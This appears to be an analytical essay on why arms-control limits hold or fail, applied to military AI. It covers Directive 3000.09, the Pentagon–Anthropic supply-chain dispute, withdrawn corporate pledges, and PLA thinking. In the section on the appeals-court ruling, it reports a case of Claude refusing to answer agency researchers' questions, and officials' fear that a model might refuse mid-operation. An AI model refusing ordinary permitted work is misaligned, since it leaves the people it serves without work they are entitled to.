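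Morrow also found that states complied less with rules that a soldier could break alone. One soldier can shoot a prisoner, but a gas attack takes generals, supply officers and trained crews. His later book, *Order within anarchy*, adds that violations tend to come early in a war. This fits the submarine rules and suggests that a rule has to be ready for the first day of fighting.

These explanations can all be partly right. Fear of retaliation best explains whom Japan and Iraq chose to attack with chemical weapons, but most armies never got to the point of choosing a target, and a taboo is the best explanation for that.

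### A biased set of cases

Governments tend to sign the limits that are easy to keep, so their record on signed limits can overstate how well they would keep others. Suppose they consider 100 possible limits. Twenty cover weapons that states have little interest in, and states would keep 19 of those. The other 80 cover valuable weapons, and states would keep only 20. If governments sign all of the first group and four of the second, and keep one of those four, they will have kept 20 of 24 limits, or 83%. If they had signed all 100, they would have kept 39%. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made a similar point in 1996, arguing that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little beyond what the states would have done anyway.

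The bias can also make treaties look weaker than they are. Beth Simmons, another political scientist, warns that comparing states that ratified a treaty with states that didn't may miss part of its effect, because a state can adopt a norm without ratifying the treaty. The United States did not ratify the Geneva Protocol until 1975, so a simple comparison would treat its restraint in the Second World War as uninfluenced by the treaty.

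Undiscovered cheating can lead to a more worrying error, which is to count a broken limit as kept. A scholar writing in 1978 could have listed the Biological Weapons Convention as a success because the Soviet Union's secret weapons program had not yet been exposed. Some limits that seem to be holding now may also have been broken in secret.

Japan's rulers almost gave up guns for about 250 years, the longest success that Scharre and Lamberth describe. The case offers little evidence about limits between rivals, because those rulers had already defeated their rivals at home and faced little threat from abroad. In 1607 the government moved the gunsmiths to one city, and it later paid them salaries whether or not they made anything. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's coastal cannons were more than 200 years old and fired shot of six to eight pounds, while the American guns fired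 64-pound shot.

### How far the cases carry over to AI

Scharre and Lamberth compare a ban on all military AI to a promise in the 1890s to fight without industry. States never tried that, but they did limit particular industrial products. The history of those limits is therefore more useful for judging limits on particular uses of AI than for judging a total ban.

The submarine rules are the closest precedent for a rule that a drone must stay in contact with its operator. The 1936 protocol required submarines to give up their ability to hide, and a contact rule would require drones like Russia's V2U to give up their ability to work through jamming. An army that was losing to jamming would probably drop the contact rule as fast as the US Navy dropped the protocol. A rule that let the operator set the target, area and time in advance would restrict drones less and might last longer.

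Campaigners often cite the blinding-laser ban as a model for banning weapons that target people. That ban came before armies relied on the lasers. A ban on drones that hunt people might still come early enough, because few armies are known to use them, and its purpose would be easy to state. But violations would be harder to spot than laser injuries, and armies would have no good substitute for the drones. Dazzlers, which impair sight only temporarily, gave armies most of what they wanted from blinding lasers, but a drone that can attack only vehicles is little help against infantry in a trench.

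Scharre and Lamberth suggest banning all small armed drones, whether or not they choose their own targets, because autonomous targeting software can be hidden. Cold War treaties similarly banned whole classes of missile, including those without nuclear warheads. A ban on small armed drones would have been reasonable in 2015. But Russia and Ukraine have since used millions of small drones, and neither they nor the armies learning from them would give up all of these drones to get rid of the autonomous ones.

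A state with secure nuclear forces would gain almost nothing by breaking a promise to keep people in charge of nuclear launch. Few people could break it, because a president and a few generals would have to approve an automatic launch system, while a drone operator might be able to turn on an autonomous mode alone. If Morrow's finding about individual soldiers applies to AI, states will keep the nuclear promise better than any rule about drones.

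Battleships may be the nearest precedent for very large AI data centres. Britain, the United States and Japan agreed in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to limit their battleship tonnage in a ratio of 5:5:3, to avoid a ruinous race. The treaty had no inspections, perhaps because a battleship takes years to build in a shipyard that others can watch. It held for more than a decade, though the navies put some of their money into cruisers instead. Japan came to resent its smaller share and gave notice in 1934 that it would leave. China has roughly a fifth as much AI computing capacity as the United States, so a freeze at present levels would give it a worse ratio than the one Japan rejected.

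## Whether limits survive inside the competing states

A government that promises other countries restraint also has to get its own armed forces, companies and successors to comply. When Japanese Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted further naval limits in London in 1930, the naval staff accused him of overriding the military, and a nationalist shot him that November.

Competition has put pressure on domestic rules for military AI. Most of the evidence comes from the United States, because courts, auditors and reporters there can force the disclosure of some of it.

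### What the Pentagon's directive requires

Directive 3000.09, the main American rule on autonomous weapons, does not ban any type of weapon. Developers must test a weapon in realistic conditions and show that it will finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do this, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions.

Senior Pentagon officials must approve most new autonomous weapons twice. Before development begins, the under secretaries for policy and for research and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military uses the weapon, the under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and the vice chairman must all agree. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review if the military need is urgent, but can't waive the separate legal review.

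Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised guns that protect crewed ships from incoming missiles and semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. The operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. Just Security describes a swarm sent after a formation that scatters before the drones arrive 20 minutes later. If the drones then search the area for individual tanks, it is unclear whether they are still attacking the group the operator chose. Under a generous reading, an army could field a swarm that hunts for targets without senior review.

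The directive's standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is loose on purpose. According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the right level depends on where and how an army uses the weapon. This makes sense for a rule that covers both ship defences and drones over a city, but it also means a rival can't tell from the directive how much judgment an American officer will exercise.

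The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) set an early September deadline for the update that Trump ordered in June 2026, and it requires a review every year. The Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text probably still applies. Yearly reviews will help the rules keep up with the technology, but they will also give each defence secretary a regular chance to loosen the rules.

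### The push for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memo on 9 January 2026, calling for an "'AI-first' warfighting force" (quoted in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). He told officials to make new commercial models available to the military within 30 days of their public release, and created a board that could waive internal requirements standing in the way. He also argued that moving too slowly was riskier than using AI that was imperfectly aligned with its users' intentions. Directive 3000.09 is an internal requirement, but there is no public evidence that the board has waived any of it.

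In April the Joint Staff revised the doctrine that tells American forces how to choose targets. It describes a future move from systems in which a person starts each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. The doctrine adds that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and expands the guidance on protecting civilians. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself.

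That reply describes the present and the doctrine is a forecast, so both may be accurate. But the forecast matters for the understanding Scott Bessent described after Shenzhen. If American planners expect to need machines that start attacks while people watch, they have a reason to interpret "human involvement" as monitoring.

In 2021 the Pentagon issued six principles for responsible AI, which call for monitoring systems in use, among other things. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the more than 300 AI projects under way and published the results in October 2026. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four said their projects' requirements were not aligned with them, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system after deployment, KJZZ reports. The office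 that teaches staff about the principles had filled three of its ten authorised posts.

Ten projects are too few to represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figure is harder to dismiss, particularly as the Pentagon didn't expect to fill the empty posts. In May 2025 Hegseth also cut the staff of the office that independently checks whether new weapons work, from 94 to 46. The directive still requires rigorous testing, but fewer people outside the weapons programmes can now check whether it happens.

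Approval can be faster without being careless. In September 2026 Hegseth told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of getting the information they need, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. A net that catches drones doesn't need a year of legal review, and delay leaves troops exposed. The memo also requires anyone who rejects a commander's request to sign an explanation, which gives cautious officials a reason to approve.

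On 30 September Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer, to spread drones and robots through the armed forces. The command is still a plan. A memo obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* sets a target of October 2027 for it to start work and a deadline of 7 January for giving Trump a nominee to lead it. The president can create the command himself, but the Senate would have to approve its commander and some of its planned buying powers may need legislation, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*.

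The command's approved mission is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning that American drones should cost less than what they destroy. The command would raise few questions about human control if it bought only remotely piloted drones, but the Pentagon will probably judge its leaders on how many systems they deliver. A Senate committee's defence bill would create a similar command with authority over operational testing, so the same organisation might both promote the weapons and decide whether they are ready.

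### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A domestic conflict over these limits began with a Pentagon contract for Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The Pentagon had used Claude for military purposes since 2024. In January 2026 it asked for the right to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. Anthropic refused to allow Claude's use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

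Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in February that autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were too unreliable to run them and could endanger soldiers and civilians. He objected to mass surveillance on principle. AI could assemble scattered, individually harmless data into a picture of any citizen's life, and he thought the law had not caught up with this.

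The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports. It objected to a supplier deciding what the armed forces may do. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Officials also worried that people could die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.)

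The Pentagon has a good point about democracy, since voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's board. A general also shouldn't have to ask a company's permission in the middle of a battle. But these are reasons to buy from another supplier. The Pentagon's argument also relies on the law to set the limits, and no American statute forbids autonomous weapons in general. The main restriction is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon writes itself, so "all lawful purposes" includes any use of these weapons that the Pentagon later allows itself.

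The government went much further than cancelling the contract. On 27 February and 3 March it declared Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, ordered every federal agency to stop using its products permanently, and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even business unrelated to the military. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) lists these sanctions and calls the government's record justifying them "slim".

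Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the sanctions in March and ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. She found that the government had misused a law aimed at sabotage by adversaries and unconstitutionally punished the company for speaking out. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that she gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when an essential supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology".

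The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the government on 25 September. The second law covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate a product, and the majority held that this doesn't require bad intent, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. The judges accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations, even if the company had no access to the model after delivery. They cited a case in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. They also found that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice.

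*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, notes that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals the court cited and that the government kept using Claude after declaring it a risk. Both facts make the emergency look less urgent. The firm also asks whether the ruling would let the Pentagon blacklist a haulage company that won't send drivers into a war zone without protection.

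On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse thought a rehearing was likely (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own contracts. The California ruling permanently blocks the wider sanctions, so a contractor can still use Claude in its civilian business.

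Whatever the courts decide, other suppliers have seen what can happen to a company that refuses. The June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit government use of their technology. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* links this order to the Anthropic dispute. Agencies can grant exceptions for at most a year, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

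OpenAI, which reached a deal with the Pentagon hours after Trump turned against Anthropic, says it has kept similar limits. Its contracts allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", according to a July statement quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contract wording OpenAI released in February was narrower. It ruled out independent control of autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human in the loop. OpenAI said the contract fixed the rules as they stood in February, and that its models would run only in the cloud, not aboard weapons. If so, the limit has some force, but it depends more on where the models run and on the Pentagon's own policy than on a ban.

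A company's refusal also has little effect if the customer can go elsewhere. Suppose the Pentagon has four capable suppliers, each with a 70% chance of refusing a particular use. If they decide independently, at least one will agree about 76% of the time. Only a law, or an agreement among all four to refuse, would ensure that none does.

### Pledges that Google and Anthropic withdrew

In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven, Google promised not to design AI for weapons or for surveillance that broke international norms. It dropped the promise on 4 February 2025. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, another senior executive, wrote that companies were competing for AI leadership while geopolitics was growing more complex. They thought democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared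 values should build AI that supports national security. Google's new principles still promise human oversight and respect for international law, but those conditions would allow a good deal of weapons work.

Anthropic weakened a different promise on 24 February 2026, three days before the government's first sanctions. Its 2023 policy had committed it to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind, but the new version drops that commitment. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world might be less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* magazine that one-sided commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. The company said it would still consider delaying development if it led the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant, and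 promised regular public reports on risk.

The pause promise had nothing to do with weapons, and the Pentagon dispute doesn't seem to have caused the change. Within the same week, though, Anthropic gave up that promise, which might have let rivals overtake it, and kept its limit on autonomous weapons, which lost it a large government customer but probably didn't slow its research.

Google and Anthropic both blamed rivals, as the sceptics would predict. That explanation also supports the case for shared limits, since a company that continues only because its rivals won't stop should be willing to stop if they do. Amodei's September call to pace AI development is consistent with this. But Google stood to gain from defence contracts and Anthropic from newer models, so competition may not have been their only reason.

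### What Congress could make permanent

Congress can write a policy into law so that the next defence secretary can't remove it with a memo. In March 2026 Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Democrat who used to work at the Pentagon, introduced the AI Guardrails Act. It would bar the Pentagon from killing people with autonomous weapons without human authorisation, using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, or using AI to launch a nuclear weapon. Adam Schiff, another Democratic senator, was also drafting a bill to keep humans responsible for decisions to kill. Neither proposal appears to have become law, and Republicans controlled both chambers at the time.

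The laws passed so far mostly require reporting. The Pentagon must report to Congress every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, and a law from late 2025 requires it to tell Congress when it waives the directive's senior review. If Congress published just the totals, a rival could learn whether the Pentagon had waived the review once or 20 times in three years.

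Nuclear weapons are the exception. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. Trump has revoked some of Joe Biden's restrictions on military AI, but he can't revoke a statute by memorandum. This statement of policy is hard to enforce in court, but it commits the United States in domestic law to roughly what Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed in Lima.

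### China's search for speed and command

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Chinese strategists call this "intelligentised" warfare. AI might help an army that hasn't fought a major war since 1979 and doubts its own officers. Since 2015, Chinese military newspapers have complained about the "five incapables", meaning commanders who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. Using software that proposes a plan could seem quicker than retraining a generation of officers.

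Some of the best evidence comes from military purchasing. *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), by Ryan Fedasiuk, Jennifer Melot and Ben Murphy of Georgetown University, found 343 AI contracts among some 66,000 PLA purchasing records from 2020. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed their system, built on the Chinese model DeepSeek, could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. The claim does not show whether the assessments were any good or whether the PLA uses the system.

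Chinese military writers also worry about losing control of AI, and their fears resemble those of American officers. In dozens of Chinese journal articles reviewed in Sam Bresnick's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), writers doubted that the PLA had enough good data or could trust AI in combat, and feared that AI might escalate a crisis. In July 2025 the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper, published a warning that humanoid robots could kill indiscriminately or by accident and leave their users facing legal charges and moral condemnation.

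The Communist Party has a further reason to keep the promise Xi made in Lima. Mao Zedong taught that the Party must command the army, and political officers still share authority with commanders in PLA units. Xi has removed many of his most senior generals since 2023. A leader that suspicious of his officers would hardly want a machine to start a war he hadn't ordered.

The same interest could weaken human control lower in the chain of command. If Xi trusts software in Beijing more than a colonel near Taiwan, he might use AI to watch the colonel and send him detailed orders, which would leave the colonel less room to question a bad target. The Party would be in command, which could satisfy "human control" as Xi uses the phrase, but nobody close enough to see the mistake would have the authority to stop the attack.

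This evidence is thin. A journal article may reflect policy, or only its author's wish for a research grant. Censors decide which worries reach print, and a purchase order doesn't show how soldiers use the equipment. China has published no known counterpart to Directive 3000.09. No Chinese auditor has published a survey of weapons projects, and no Chinese AI company has sued the military over a contract. Chinese law obliges companies to assist intelligence work, so a refusal like Anthropic's would be very risky and might never become known. American officials therefore can't assume either that the PLA has no internal limits or that it follows the ones its writers recommend.

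Russia has told other governments that its defence ministry adopted a concept for AI weapons in 2022, and it says humans must keep control over them. But it insists that each state may decide what form that control takes, and that limits on a weapon's targets, area or operating time can count as control. On that view, a drone with no radio link may still be under human control because a person chose where to send it. The drones that investigators recovered in Zaporizhzhia fit this description. Russia is fighting a long war and its courts don't restrain the military, so domestic limits there probably last only as long as commanders find them useful.

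### Which limits lasted

| Limit | What happened | Did keeping it also serve the military or its leaders? |
|---|---|---|
| Google's pledge on weapons | Google dropped it in 2025 | No |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 | No |
| Anthropic's contract limits | The company kept them and lost its Pentagon business | No, according to the Pentagon |
| American principles for responsible AI | Still in force, with uneven use and few staff | Partly |
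| Testing and legal review of American weapons | Still required, with a smaller testing office | Yes, since untested weapons fail |
| Human control of nuclear launch | The United States and China have kept the commitment, as far as anyone knows | Yes, it keeps leaders in command |
| Party command of the PLA | Kept, for the Party's own reasons | Yes |

The pattern roughly fits Thomas Schelling's argument about self-interest. The military limits that lasted were ones that armies and leaders had reasons to keep anyway. In the table, only a company clearly kept a limit at great sacrifice, and it couldn't make the army keep that limit too.

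These cases may overstate how often limits fail, because a limit that works quietly doesn't lead to a lawsuit. Limits that armies keep for selfish reasons can save lives, and Schelling would have thought them the best kind. But they aren't evidence that a promise to a rival changes what an army does when keeping the promise is against the army's interests.

### How a joint statement would show up at home

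The overdue revision of Directive 3000.09 is the nearest test of the Shenzhen understanding. If Trump and Xi's conversation changed American practice, the revision should specify which operations need a person's approval and at what rank, and it should end the deputy secretary's power to waive that approval in urgent cases. A directive that repeated the 2023 wording could fit Bessent's description without changing American practice.

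A change in a weapon would be stronger evidence. Just Security mentions Project Whiplash, an American effort to build armed jet skis that could eventually become fully autonomous. If the Pentagon added a recall link or an approval step to such a craft, accepted the delay, and cited the understanding as its reason, sceptics would need to account for that decision.

In China, analysts could look for the same change in the PLA's purchasing notices, training rules and exercises. They would have to compare it with changes in software the understanding doesn't cover, such as systems that route supply trucks. Suppose that before Shenzhen, 8 of 20 notices for targeting software required a person to confirm each target, and a year later 16 of 20 did. That would suggest the understanding had an effect, unless the share of notices requiring human confirmation had risen just as much for the supply truck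 systems. In that case, Chinese engineers were probably becoming more careful for reasons of their own. The PLA also publishes fewer of these notices than it used to, so analysts may fail to find a requirement only because the document containing it wasn't published.

The two governments could make the search much easier by exchanging the orders they sent to their own forces after the summit. An order telling a fleet commander when an uncrewed ship may fire would take a page or two and needn't reveal how the ship works. If neither side could produce one, the understanding probably never reached the people who would have to follow it.
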